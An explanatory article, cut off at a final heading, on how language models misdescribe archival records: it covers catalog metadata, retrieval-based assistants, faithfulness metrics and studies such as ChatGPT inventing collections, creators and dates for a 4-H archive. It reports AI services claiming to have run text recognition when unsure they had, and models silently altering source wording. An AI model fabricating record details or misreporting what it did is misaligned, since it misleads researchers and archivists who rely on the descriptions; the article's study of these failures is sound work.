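# Faithfulness failures when language models summarize and describe institutional records

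## Archival description and where language models now write it

Archival description is the text and structured data from which users learn what records an institution holds, who made them and what they contain. Archivists have traditionally written it, but since 2023 archives, libraries and government offices have also tried using language models, first in small experiments with ChatGPT and now in commercial cataloging products and public services. The models write titles and summaries, fill in catalog fields, condense case files and answer questions about historical collections. Few people who use these texts will ever consult the records they describe, so they are unlikely to notice errors.

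### Records and how archivists describe them

In archival terms, a record is a document that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it. In a nineteenth-century prison register, for example, a clerk wrote one line for each arrival, giving the prisoner's name, age, offense, sentence and date of admission, because the prison had to know whom it held and until when. Genealogists and historians now use these entries for purposes the clerk did not have in mind. A modern example is the case file, which contains everything an office gathered while dealing with one person or matter, such as a pension claim. It usually holds forms, letters, interview notes, internal memos and a decision. These papers often contradict one another because different people wrote them at different times and with different aims.

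Archivists keep together records that share a provenance, meaning a documented origin and history, and describe the whole group before its parts. The surviving records of one prison, for example, would form a collection. Within it, each series contains records of one kind, such as the admission registers or the governor's correspondence. The correspondence is divided into folders, and each folder into items, such as single letters. By convention, archivists state a fact only once, at the highest level where it applies. A page taken out of its folder can therefore lack information a reader needs to understand it, even the name of the office that produced it.

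A finding aid is a guide to one collection, describing it from the whole down to series, folders or items. It can be very short. Bucciferro's *Attacking the Backlog* (2008) explains that a basic description of a series at the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) consists of a title with dates, a note on the arrangement, the quantity and a paragraph on scope and content. Even a description this short helps researchers. In Bucciferro's example, they could now find a series under a title about the dedication of the Lincoln Memorial, where they might once have seen only "Miscellaneous Records".

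Libraries, and archives that put single items online, also use catalog records. A catalog record describes an item in fields called metadata elements. The simplest set in wide use is Dublin Core, which began at a 1995 workshop in Dublin, Ohio. It has fifteen optional elements: title, creator, subject, description, publisher, contributor, date, type, format, identifier, source, language, relation, coverage and rights. For a prison register, a cataloger can copy the date and perhaps the title from the volume. The cataloger has to judge other elements, such as what the volume is about and whether anyone still holds rights in it.

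Subject is often the hardest field to fill in, because catalogers generally cannot describe it in their own words. They must choose from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted terms. The best known in English is the Library of Congress Subject Headings. A book on cars gets the heading "Automobiles" whether its author wrote cars, autos or motorcars, so one search finds every such book. An item with the wrong heading is missing from relevant searches and appears in irrelevant ones.

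### Why description is scarce

An estimated 70 to 80 percent of institutional collections remain unprocessed, according to earlier work cited in *‘Appears to be about’* (Wise, Fenlon and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT on the archive of a youth organization. Processing means arranging, describing and housing records so that people can use them.

The 70 to 80 percent range is old and rough, and it probably fits small and poorly funded archives better than a national one. One of its sources, Bucciferro's article, covers only NARA's textual records in Washington, 74 percent of which were not processed well enough for researchers to identify easily what they wanted. A third lacked even basics such as titles or dates. NARA calculated that it would need at least 4,000 employees to process, rehouse and review everything adequately, and it had fewer than 140 in Washington working on textual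 records. It has since caught up considerably. NARA's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) lists 89 percent of unclassified holdings as processed, some 4.8 million cubic feet, although about 100,000 cubic feet of new unprocessed records arrive every year.

Archivists have deliberately loosened the meaning of "processed", so a collection with that label may have been described only coarsely. In their 2005 article "More Product, Less Process", the American archivists Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner asked, in effect, how little work on a collection would still meet users' needs. Archivists were spending time on fine arrangement and removing staples in some collections while others sat unseen. Greene and Meissner wanted them to describe everything coarsely first and save detailed work for the collections that justified it. *MPLP 10 Years Later* recounts how the idea spread from processing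 to much of archival administration, including digital collections. One library told the Association of Research Libraries that it had traditionally counted a collection as processed once it was in series with a folder-level inventory, but that its backlog was forcing it to redefine the term.

Much processed archival material has no description below the series or folder level. Language models could help fill this gap because they can write item-level descriptions with little human labor, but they reduce the labor of checking those descriptions much less. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the U.S. National Archives and Records Administration had put 455 million digitized pages online, out of the equivalent of more than 13 billion pages on paper, film and other analog formats. At one minute a page, a person would need roughly 3,800 working years to check descriptions of the online pages alone.

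Born-digital records, which began as computer files and include emails, spreadsheets and social media posts, make the problem worse. Jaillant (2022) wrote that the vast majority of digital cultural data in archives is inaccessible. Australian agencies estimated their digital holdings at 1,028,246 terabytes in 2025, up from 424,902 a year earlier, according to the National Archives of Australia's *Check-up 2025 Whole-of-Government Summary Report* (2026). Some of that increase probably reflects how they counted. In Britain, UKRI's *AI for accountability* estimates that a human reviewer can get through about 200,000 records a year and that the Cabinet Office's digital backlog would take 59 years. Those figures are for sensitivity review, the search for personal or confidential material before release. The same files also need to be described, which is a separate task.

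The fullest recent study of the mass of born-digital records is *Sifting the Digital Heap* (2026), a scoping study from GLOW, a project on government records and AI that Lise Jaillant leads at Loughborough University. It draws on workshops with the Cabinet Office and 27 interviews in the United Kingdom and the United States, according to an announcement by the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI). Interviewees said repeatedly that there are now more born-digital records than people can handle. John Sheridan of the UK National Archives expected good workflows to resemble a series of sieves, in which simple tools detect file types and pick out names, then machine learning and language models find the more valuable material for an expert to look at. Models in such a workflow mostly sort records. But the study also found that users accustomed to ChatGPT increasingly expect summaries instead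 of raw documents, and answers drawn from several collections at once, and a model has to write text to meet those expectations.

### Current uses

Language models write archival description most directly through description tools. Wise and colleagues list several, among them JSTOR's Seeklight and the AI Metadata Assistant in Alma, a library management system. NARA's ongoing pilot generates descriptions for digital objects and extracts names and other entities from them. In its inventory of AI uses, NARA presents the pilot as a way to make billions of objects searchable without years of manual processing. Reilly's *AI-Assisted Description and Community Engagement at the National Archives and Records Administration* (December 2025) covers this work alongside volunteers' transcription for the same catalog.

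Transcription is further along. NARA reports that in fiscal year 2025 it worked with the genealogy organization FamilySearch to add text that AI had extracted from over 2.3 million pages of Revolutionary War pension files. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *More work for who*, an archivist's account of the 2025 Society of American Archivists (SAA) conference, describes a talk by a speaker from the transcription platform FromThePage. The speaker said that the platform had once assumed records would already have some description, but that institutions had begun digitizing records in order to get transcriptions and descriptions from them.

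Government offices also use language models to summarize files that are still in use, as the UK Home Office does with asylum interviews. The European Parliament's Archibot is an archival assistant, a chatbot that retrieves documents from an archive and writes an answer from them. NARA was testing this type of search in December 2024. Some institutions use the technology only internally. The National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* lists text summarization, transcription and the extraction of descriptions as internal uses, and lists no uses in dealings with the public.

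The best figures on how common this is come from Australia, where the National Archives surveyed 175 agencies between September and December 2025. Of these, 87 percent used AI for some purpose. Among the AI users, 15 percent applied it to information management and 8 percent, or about a dozen agencies, used it to create metadata. The Ontario Museum Association's *AI in Museums* (2026) reports that 43 percent of respondents did not use AI for work, but only 12 of its 75 responses came from archives.

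The main source for the United States is a national survey of archival workers, which Adediran, Baker and colleagues (2025) presented to the SAA on July 30, 2025, in *AI is for Access*. They contacted 95 professional groups that spring, received 502 responses and kept 386. In their abstract, they describe adoption so far as limited to specific functions. The Rockefeller archivist who attended the session reported that managers used AI more than newer staff did. Baker, Velasquez-Fidler and Wachtel Litwin (2026) presented the results for the Mid-Atlantic region on May 1, 2026, in *Session 12*. An attendee from Wake Forest University's ZSR Library reported that these results covered 98 people, that most of the use was at larger institutions, and that common tools included ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the speech transcription system Whisper. The survey was voluntary, and people with strong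 views about AI may well have been more likely to answer. A count of users also doesn't show how many descriptions a model wrote, or how many of those a person checked.

### From page image to catalog entry

The process usually starts with a scan or photograph. Software turns the image into text, using optical character recognition (OCR) if the page is printed and handwriting recognition if it is handwritten. A language model then receives the text with an instruction, such as to write a two-sentence summary or a Dublin Core record. Many current models also accept the image directly. This skips the separate recognition step, but it leaves no intermediate text to compare with the page unless someone also asks for a transcription.

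A language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the instruction, the page and whatever it has already written:

P(next token | instruction, page, text so far)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token's probability depends on both the page and patterns from the model's vast training text. The procedure doesn't mark which words come from the page and which from the patterns.

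An invented line from a prison register shows where errors can enter: "Jno. Hanley, 19, larceny, 6 mos., 3 Feb. 1874." The scan may cut off the margin, where the clerk noted an early release. Handwriting recognition may turn 1874 into 1871. "Jno." is an old abbreviation for John, but a model may well expand it to Jonathan. A summary might omit the length of the sentence, or call Hanley a young Irish thief, though the line gives no nationality and "thief" is a harsher word than the clerk's. In the subject element, the model may produce a phrase that looks like a Library of Congress heading but is not one, or a genuine heading such as "Juvenile delinquents" that does not fit a man of nineteen. Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so a misread date passes into the summary, the date field and the search index with no sign that the handwriting was unclear.

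A case file can also be too long for the model to take in at once. The software then has to split the file, summarize the parts and then summarize the summaries, and each round can lose details. If a letter on page 300 corrects a statement on page 12, the two may end up in different parts. A model given a single folder also lacks the context in the series description above it unless someone supplies that description.

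### How an archival assistant answers

An archival assistant runs a search before it writes, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG is common enough in the field that a community group maintains a running list of library and archive projects. The Bentley Historical Library's *Preparation*, a reading list for a symposium on archival reference, points participants to that list. NARA's experiment followed the same pattern. Reilly (2024), in *Testing and Evaluation of AI-Driven Search and AI-Assisted Description*, outlined the steps: a user asked a question in ordinary language, a semantic search ran in the background, and AI generated a summary.

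Semantic search matches by meaning where keyword search matches by words. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar matters get similar vectors. It then converts the user's question in the same way. A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

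similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system gives the language model the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. Many assistants also link to the documents so that users can read them.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) ties the answer more closely to the archive than a model's training alone would. *Sifting the Digital Heap* presents RAG, combined with a standard for connecting models to outside data called the Model Context Protocol, as a way to bring AI search into line with archival values such as provenance and authenticity. But the search can cover only what someone has digitized and turned into text, including any transcription errors. The system may retrieve a passage without the page that qualifies it, or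 treat two men called John Hanley as one. Questions about totals are especially prone to error. If a user asks how many prisoners in the register were under twenty, a system that works from ten passages cannot count the rest, yet it may still return a number. And when an assistant reports that it found nothing about a person, the user cannot tell from the reply whether the archive holds no such record or the search missed it.

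## What a faithful summary or description is

A summary or description is faithful when it agrees with its source, the record or file it stands for, even if the source is wrong. If a clerk wrote down the wrong date, a faithful summary gives that date. Readers use summaries and descriptions to learn what a record contains, and correcting the date without saying so would mislead them.

A text can depart from its source through fabrication, omission or a framing shift. A fabrication is a statement that the source does not support, which AI researchers usually call a hallucination. An omission leaves out something in the source that the reader needs. A framing shift changes the emphasis, tone or implied judgment, and it can happen even when each stated fact is correct.

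Faithfulness is easy to confuse with truth, completeness, neutrality and usefulness. Truth is agreement with the world, so a faithful summary of a letter that contains lies can be false. Completeness is how much of the source the summary keeps. No summary is complete, so an omission counts against faithfulness only if the reader needed the missing part. Neutrality is a quality of tone, and a neutral summary of a furious writer's letter is unfaithful if the reader can't tell that the writer was furious. Usefulness depends on who is reading and why, and some faithful descriptions are useful to no one.

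### A committee minute from 1911

This invented minute is short enough to score by hand:

> Sanitary Committee, 14 March 1911. Alderman Pryce in the chair, six members present. Read a letter from Mrs. Ellen Dunn of Tanner's Court. Mrs. Dunn requested that the Council repair the drain there. The Medical Officer reported that two children in the Court had died of typhoid. The Surveyor put the cost of repair at £40. Resolved, that the repair stand over for one year. Mr. Hale dissented. Next meeting 11 April.

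Suppose a model summarizes the record like this: "The Sanitary Committee met on 14 March 1911 with Alderman Pryce in the chair. It heard a letter from Ellen Dunn of Tanner's Court, who asked for the drain there to be repaired. The committee put the repair off for a year because it lacked funds."

The minute breaks down into ten facts. A historian of public health might call four of them essential.

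| Fact in the minute | Essential? | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The committee met on 14 March 1911 | No | Yes |
| Alderman Pryce took the chair | No | Yes |
| Six members attended | No | No |
| Ellen Dunn of Tanner's Court wrote a letter | No | Yes |
| She requested repair of the drain | Yes | Yes |
| The Medical Officer reported two typhoid deaths | Yes | No |
| The Surveyor put the cost at £40 | No | No |
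| The committee put the repair off for a year | Yes | Yes |
| Mr. Hale dissented | Yes | No |
| The next meeting was on 11 April | No | No |

The summary makes six claims. Five are the facts marked "Yes" in the last column, and the sixth, the lack of funds, is not in the minute. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the source's facts that the summary includes.

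precision = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

coverage = 5/10 = 0.50

essential-fact coverage = 2/4 = 0.50

Despite its precision of 0.83, the summary makes the committee's decision look like ordinary budgeting, when the committee had left a drain unrepaired after two children died, over one member's objection. The fabricated reason and the missing deaths both contribute to this impression, but neither score reflects their combined effect because each error is counted separately.

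The two coverage figures are equal here only by coincidence. If the summary mentioned the typhoid deaths instead of Alderman Pryce, coverage would stay at 5/10 and essential-fact coverage would rise to 3/4. Deciding which facts are essential is a judgment that always depends on the reader. For someone researching the Pryce family, the chairman's name is the only fact that matters. Because the list is a judgment, it's safer to write it before seeing the summary.

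If one word of the summary were changed so that Mrs. Dunn "demanded" the repair, a lenient checker would accept this as a paraphrase, and all three scores would stay the same. A strict checker would reject the claim, and the scores would fall to 4/6, 4/10 and 1/4, just as they would if the summary said she requested a new school. An archivist could not tell from either result that the summary had made a polite petitioner aggressive. Detecting this requires another kind of test, such as changing only the petitioner's sex in the source and comparing the summaries.

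### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

The claim about lack of funds goes beyond the minute without contradicting it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material from somewhere else. "Mr. Hale requested the repair" would be intrinsic, since Hale and the request both appear in the minute but the request was not his. "For lack of funds" is extrinsic because it does not come from the minute.

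Later writers often define "intrinsic" as "contradicts the source", which is mostly right. But one of the paper's own examples is a summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, and the only problem the paper identifies is that the article did not confirm this.

Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators each judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The summaries were written by four systems that predate ChatGPT and by the BBC's own journalists. Between 73 and 79 percent of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77 percent of the journalists'. The journalists' hallucinations were nearly always extrinsic, meaning that they added information absent from the article. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these additions were true, whereas over 90 percent of the hallucinations from even the best system were wrong. The systems are obsolete, so their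 error rates are little guide to those of current models. But the journalists' result still shows that checking a summary only against its source cannot distinguish a well-informed writer from a system that makes things up.

The distinction also affects how much work checking takes. A reviewer can catch a contradiction by finding one passage in the record, but has to read the whole record to be sure that a statement goes beyond it. That is easy for a nine-sentence minute and very slow for a 400-page case file.

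### The courtroom standard

Librarians were assessing the quality of catalog records long before language models wrote any. In *A Conceptual Framework for Metadata Quality Assessment*, Margaritopoulos, Margaritopoulos and colleagues (2008) took their standard from the courtroom oath to tell "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". They treated each digital item as a fact in a case and its catalog record as the testimony of the only witness. "The truth" stands for correctness, "the whole truth" for completeness, and "nothing but the truth" for relevance.

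In this framework, a value fails the "nothing but the truth" criterion, relevance, when it is correct but doesn't suit the context. For example, the keywords that a photography museum gives a picture may be irrelevant when a course on image processing uses the same picture. The framework classes fabricated values as incorrect rather than irrelevant.

Completeness also has a narrow meaning. A record is complete if the fields that matter under the institution's rules are filled in, and a subject field containing "committee business" counts as filled. Wise and colleagues could therefore find ChatGPT's records for a youth organization's archive mostly complete but often vague.

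The witness metaphor suits faithfulness well because the witness testifies about the record, so "truth" means truth about the record and not about the events it reports. But the metaphor has no obvious place for framing. The framework rules out deception, so an accurate but slanted description would fail only if it counted as deceptive.

Margaritopoulos and colleagues also proposed having software compare fields within a record and across related records. For instance, two versions of one work should have the same creator. By the same logic, a page from a minute book covering 1910 to 1912 cannot date from 1971. Such rules take little computation and need no language model. But they only test whether descriptions agree with one another, so they will miss an error that a model repeats consistently, such as misreading the chairman's name in the same way on every page.

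### Hard cases

Suppose the minute is wrong, and the town's death register shows that four children died of typhoid in Tanner's Court by that date. A faithful summary of the minute still gives two deaths, although the true number is four. This matters to a historian because the committee may have acted on the lower figure. An archivist who knows about the register can add a note citing it, so that the reader has both numbers and their sources.

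A true addition that corrects nothing is harder to object to. For example, the summary might call the chairman "Alderman Pryce, later mayor", which is correct but appears nowhere in the minute. Maynez and colleagues would accept this, since they thought factual additions were acceptable if they improved the summary, but they noted that researchers had not agreed on the point.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of evidence for checking a summary can matter. It compared human-written summaries with the output of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On news articles about scientific papers, the human writers scored 0.69 when checkers could consult only the paper, below all five models at 0.72 to 0.75. The human writers' score rose when checkers could also search the web, because they had explained the science with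 correct background knowledge that the source-only test counted against them.

That is a good argument against source-only scoring in science journalism, but it is weaker for archives, where a reader may cite the 1911 minute as evidence that Pryce became mayor. Archivists rightly add context, but the description needs to show where that context came from. Scorers also need to define "source" in advance. The minute doesn't name the town, because the series description already does. The town's name is therefore fully supported if the source includes the series description, but a fabrication if the source is the page alone.

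The text that a model works from may itself be wrong. If handwriting recognition turns £40 into £400, a summary that repeats £400 is faithful to the transcription but not to the page, and it makes the committee's delay look prudent. A checker that sees only the transcription will miss the error. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error on 94 hand-transcribed snippets from Swiss newspapers. Their best combination of text recognition and correction by a language model still got about 5 percent of words wrong. Correction could also make the text worse. The small model Qwen3 32B tended to add text of its own, and it raised the character error rate of Apple's recognition software from 3.66 to 4.80 percent.

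Suppose the clerk had put an ethnic slur before Mrs. Dunn's name. A description that calls her "an Irish resident" may be accurate about her, but it hides what the clerk wrote, and the clerk's attitude may help explain why the drain went unrepaired. A description that repeats the slur without attributing it to the clerk makes the clerk's judgment look like the archive's. A faithful description must let readers find out that the record contains the slur, which it can do with a note or an attributed quotation, but it need not print the word in a title that appears in every search result.

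Finally, a model could describe the minute as "Minutes of a committee meeting about local matters". Nothing in this is wrong, so its precision is 1.0, higher than that of the summary with the fabricated reason, but it conveys none of the ten facts. Someone searching for typhoid, drains or the Dunn family would not find the page. Descriptions like this one score well on any measure of precision alone, so an archive that tunes its system to such a measure should expect vaguer text.

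### How automatic measures work

Nobody can count facts by hand for millions of pages, so researchers have automated the count. The software first splits the summary into claims, usually with a language model. In some methods, the model also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It heard a letter" becomes "The Sanitary Committee heard a letter from Ellen Dunn".

A model then checks each claim for entailment. A source entails a claim if anyone who accepted the source would have to accept the claim too. The checking model estimates the probability that the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the software counts the claims that pass some threshold. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied a simple version to 1,800 summaries of clinical trial records by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used whole sentences in place of claims:

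faithfulness score = sentences with P(entailment) > 0.5 / all sentences scored

The score depends on whether the checker evaluates sentences or claims. The summary of the 1911 minute has three sentences, and the third combines a supported claim (the delay) with an unsupported one (the lack of funds). The summary scores 2/3 if the checker rejects that sentence and 3/3 if it accepts the sentence because one of its claims is supported. The same summary scored 5/6 when checked claim by claim.

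Checking coverage requires the same test in reverse. Someone lists the key facts in the source, and the model tests whether the summary entails each one. Many measures omit this step. Liu and colleagues ran four published claim-based methods, FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore. All four score the claims a summary makes, so a summary could omit both typhoid deaths without losing a point on any of them.

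A newer approach replaces the arithmetic with a language model's judgment. The model receives the source, the summary and instructions, and returns a verdict or a grade, for example from 1 to 5. An archive could instruct the model to assess tone or omissions as well as whether the source supports the summary. But the grade may come without a list of claims that a person could check.

### How well the measures agree with people

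The oldest measures agree poorly with human judgments. ROUGE, for years the standard score for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.20 between the word-level version of ROUGE and human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for entailment, which measures whether the summary follows from the document. They also warned that entailment alone is easy to game, because a document always entails its own first sentence.

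More recent measures do better, though how much better depends on the material. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic metrics with human judgments on seven datasets, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. SummaC-CV, an entailment-based metric, reached 0.65 on one general benchmark and 0.70 on scientific papers. For coverage of patents, a language model's ranking matched the human one perfectly, while conventional metrics reached at most 0.74. A perfect match is easier to get when few items are ranked, so the patent result probably deserves less weight than it seems to.

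Liu and colleagues tested their five models as judges by having each one score and rank six summaries of the same source at once. When the researchers split the results into pairs, the judges agreed with the human majority about which summary was more faithful in 73 to 83 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. That is good enough to rank systems over thousands of documents, but not to approve individual descriptions that no person has checked.

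*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges with one human annotator, who labeled 492 individual sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the least accurate, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29 percent. At Qwen3-32B's rates, the judge and a person would differ on roughly 500 to 700 sentences in an archive of a thousand five-sentence descriptions. Some of these disagreements may be the person's mistakes, since the study used a single annotator. The paper's subtitle describes human labels as "not locally faithful", and someone who marks a whole summary as sound has not necessarily checked each sentence.

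Averages can also hide the errors that matter. *TrueBrief* (2026) used a model to score the faithfulness of summaries that people had already checked. The 651 without hallucinations averaged 0.97, and the 185 with a hallucination averaged 0.81, so the score tracks human judgment. But the median summary with a hallucination scored 0.83, the same as the summary of the 1911 minute, and at least one scored a perfect 1.00. A manager who saw 0.83 on a dashboard might well consider it a passing score.

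Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that a judge agreed with people notably better than existing detectors did if it first saw examples that people had labeled. Archivists setting up a judge could presumably label such examples from their own collections. A model should not grade its own work. When Liu and colleagues included each model's scores for its own work in the average, the human writers' lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on faithfulness shrank from 0.49 to 0.26 points on the five-point scale.

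Nearly all of this evidence comes from clean modern text. No published test seems to have checked whether faithfulness measures agree with human readers on old handwriting or badly damaged pages. The Swiss newspaper study by Konstantinidis and colleagues comes closest, with material from 1762 to 2001 and 384 test questions, five of them deliberately unanswerable. But its automatic scores measure correctness rather than faithfulness. They compare each answer with a reference answer, giving 75 percent of the weight to factual agreement as judged by a language model and 25 percent to similarity of meaning. An answer can match the reference and still contain a statement that no retrieved article supports.

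Researchers have paid more attention to long sources. Liu and colleagues compared judges with people on documents that included long Chinese web novels, although their agreement figures are averages over all the material. A novel is also an easier test than a case file in one way, because the papers in a case file often contradict one another. An entailment checker may pass a claim because one letter supports it, even though a later letter in the file withdraws it.

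### Rates on ordinary documents

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs the best-known ongoing test of faithfulness in summaries. In late 2025 it moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The test instructs each model to summarize using only the passage and not to infer anything. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

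Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent of summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released and far more capable, had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10 percent. One possible reason is that stronger models draw more inferences, which the instruction forbids. Rates were higher for long articles and for technically complex ones. Vectara excludes refusals from the rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult documents. For that reason, the company also publishes an answer rate.

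A general factuality ranking is a poor substitute for a test like this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, has a separate test of grounding, meaning whether an answer sticks to a document the model was given. But its overall score averages that test with tests of image questions, web search and recall of facts from training. A model that recalls facts very well can therefore rank highly even if it does poorly on grounding.

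Liu and colleagues made the newest broad comparison, using summaries they collected between March and May 2026. Its closest match to institutional records is a set of European Union legal acts in 24 languages. When the automatic checkers could use only the source as evidence, they found support for 78 to 80 percent of the claims in the models' summaries and 85 percent of the claims in the EU's official summaries.

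These figures are the share of claims found to be unsupported, whereas Vectara's are the share of summaries flagged, which is around a tenth for most of the leading models. If 22 percent of claims were really unsupported, and errors fell at random, a summary with ten claims would contain at least one error 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92), far more often than Vectara's results suggest. The claim-based checkers probably reject many statements that a careful reader would accept, which would also explain why they found no support for 15 percent of the claims in the official summaries. The gap between the human writers and the models is more informative than either absolute number. Crowd workers who read the summaries without knowing who wrote them also rated the human ones more faithful, but they found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent, so fluent prose is not a sign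 that a summary is faithful.

Detailed instructions helped the models somewhat. On a subset of 120 documents, readers preferred the human summary for faithfulness 74 percent of the time when the models had a one-sentence instruction, and 68 percent when they had detailed instructions. Asking each model to check and revise its own draft lowered the figure to 64 percent.

Liu and colleagues also had the five models write abstracts of the team's own unpublished paper, and found eight errors in the abstracts. Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators and counted eight linguistic metrics where the paper has seven. Qwen3.5 attached a made-up range of numbers to a real finding. A reader who knew the field but did not have the paper open would have had little reason to doubt these claims.

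## Fabrication: details the record does not contain

A catalog record has fields for facts that often don't appear on the item. Few photographs carry a date, and a loose page rarely names the collection it came from. An archivist can check the item's box and accompanying paperwork, or leave the field blank. A model that receives only a scan lacks this context, but in tests it has often filled in a plausible value anyway.

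### ChatGPT and the 4-H archive

In the most detailed test, Wise and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write Dublin Core records for 140 digitized items from the archive of 4-H, a U.S. youth organization. Volunteers had gathered the collection, mostly papers and photographs. The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT with informal prompts to see what results a small archive without AI expertise would get. They uploaded the items one by one and gave no background on the collection. Five coders then split up the records and compared each with its item, and a second coder reviewed 40 of them.

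On average, 69.55 percent of the elements in a record were accurate, and the median was 71.42 percent. A typical record had 14 elements, so about four were wrong. Some of those were real details in the wrong field, so fewer than 30 percent of the elements were fabricated. But the coders also accepted values that were technically correct but nearly useless, such as "4-H Subcommittee" as the creator of minutes that named a specific person.

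ChatGPT filled in most fields even when a document contained almost no text. One document read only "4-H / For Youth / For America". ChatGPT gave it a record of 15 elements and marked only four as unknown.

### Where the wrong details came from

Some details had no basis in the item. Dublin Core's relation element links an item to related material, such as the collection it belongs to. ChatGPT had no information about the collection, yet it assigned one item to "National 4-H Conference records and publications" and another to a set of reports from the cooperative extension system, neither of which exists. Someone who works in the archive would notice this at once, but an outside researcher might ask to see the collection or cite it.

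Wrong dates often came from file names. ChatGPT correctly interpreted "fa24" in one file name as the fall semester of 2024. But the date in a file name was often the date of digitization, and ChatGPT entered it as the date of creation, sometimes even when the correct date was easy to find on the item. A historical photograph dated 2024 will not appear when a user searches for the decade it was taken.

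A file called "Tape.pdf" was a scan of a VHS cassette whose label named a production company, The Production Center at Arthur Young. ChatGPT described the item as a brochure and gave its creator as a person called Arthur Young. The creator error is harder to catch than an imaginary collection, because a reviewer who looks for "Arthur Young" on the scan will find those words. In other records, ChatGPT listed people as contributors when the document only mentioned them.

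ChatGPT also copied the form of its own earlier output. After correctly giving one item's format as "application/pdf", a standard code, it labeled later items in the same chat "text/text document" and "image/scanned document", which look like standard codes but are not. An archive that processes a long batch in one session could end up with the same mistake in dozens of records.

### When an addition is right

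ChatGPT sometimes added correct facts that were not on the page, as a good cataloger would have done. When a page of the *Congressional Record* mentioned only a "Mr. Pressler", ChatGPT identified him as Senator Larry Pressler and put his full name in the item's record, so a search for that name will now find the page. It also expanded "UMCP" and "CES" in a document about tenure to the University of Maryland College Park and its Cooperative Extension Service.

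Under a strict source-only test, the senator's first name is a fabrication. Simply allowing such additions is a problem because ChatGPT arrived at Larry Pressler and at Arthur Young in much the same way, by combining a name on the item with patterns from its training text. Pressler was a senator, so he presumably appears often in that text. The text probably contains little or nothing about most people in most archives, such as the secretary of a county 4-H club, so guesses about them are far more likely to be wrong.

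ChatGPT occasionally labeled an inference as such without being asked. One subject field read "United States (assumed based on IRS reference)", so a reviewer would know what to check. More often, according to Wise and colleagues, it gave guesses and inventions without labeling them.

### Errors that begin in the transcription

In one case, ChatGPT transcribed an item and then wrote the catalog record from its own transcription. The record matched the transcription, but the transcription was false, with made-up headings, passages and contact information.

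Ordinary misreadings also carry over into descriptions. Suppose a description depends on eight words from the page, such as names, places and a date. If errors fall at random at the 5 percent word error rate of the Swiss newspaper study, the chance that at least one of the eight is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. The real figure may well be higher, because context helps a model guess ordinary words but helps little with surnames or sums of money.

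When conventional text recognition fails, it tends to leave visibly garbled words. Language models can replace them with fluent guesses. In *When AI Meets Archives*, Hribar observed this in 2025 after giving six files from the Archives of the Republic of Slovenia, dating from 1543 to 1933, to ChatGPT with GPT-5, Microsoft Copilot and three Google services built on Gemini. Some services repaired poor text by guessing from context, at times quite successfully. Replies from others included claims that text recognition had been run, or expressed uncertainty about whether it had. The confidence expressed in the replies often did not match the services' performance. The services also tended to skip handwritten passages and use only the printed text, so a summary could cover half a document without indicating that the rest was missing.

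Archivists who knew the material rated the services' answers about language, number of documents, content and title from 1 (no good) to 4 (very useful). Ratings varied little between services but widely between files. The 1933 proceedings of the Yugoslav Senate averaged 3.25, while papers on the city of Rijeka from 1560 to 1714 averaged 1.3. A wine-growing code from 1543 averaged 2.75, so age alone does not explain the gap. Ratings were highest for files that already had machine-readable text or for which the service could produce it. The services also often failed to count the pages in a file, so an archivist should not let them fill in a record's extent. Hribar did not count errors, and a low rating could mean either a vague answer or a false one.

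A model can also change a word it has read correctly. Moutran, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models*, tested seven models on pages from *Southern Architect and Building News*, a trade magazine published from 1882 to 1932. One advertisement contained a racist slur. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 cleaned up the machine-read text of that page, it replaced the slur with a neutral word. A historian searching the transcriptions for racist language would miss the advertisement. GPT-4o transcribed the slur but left it out of the summary.

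### Why models guess

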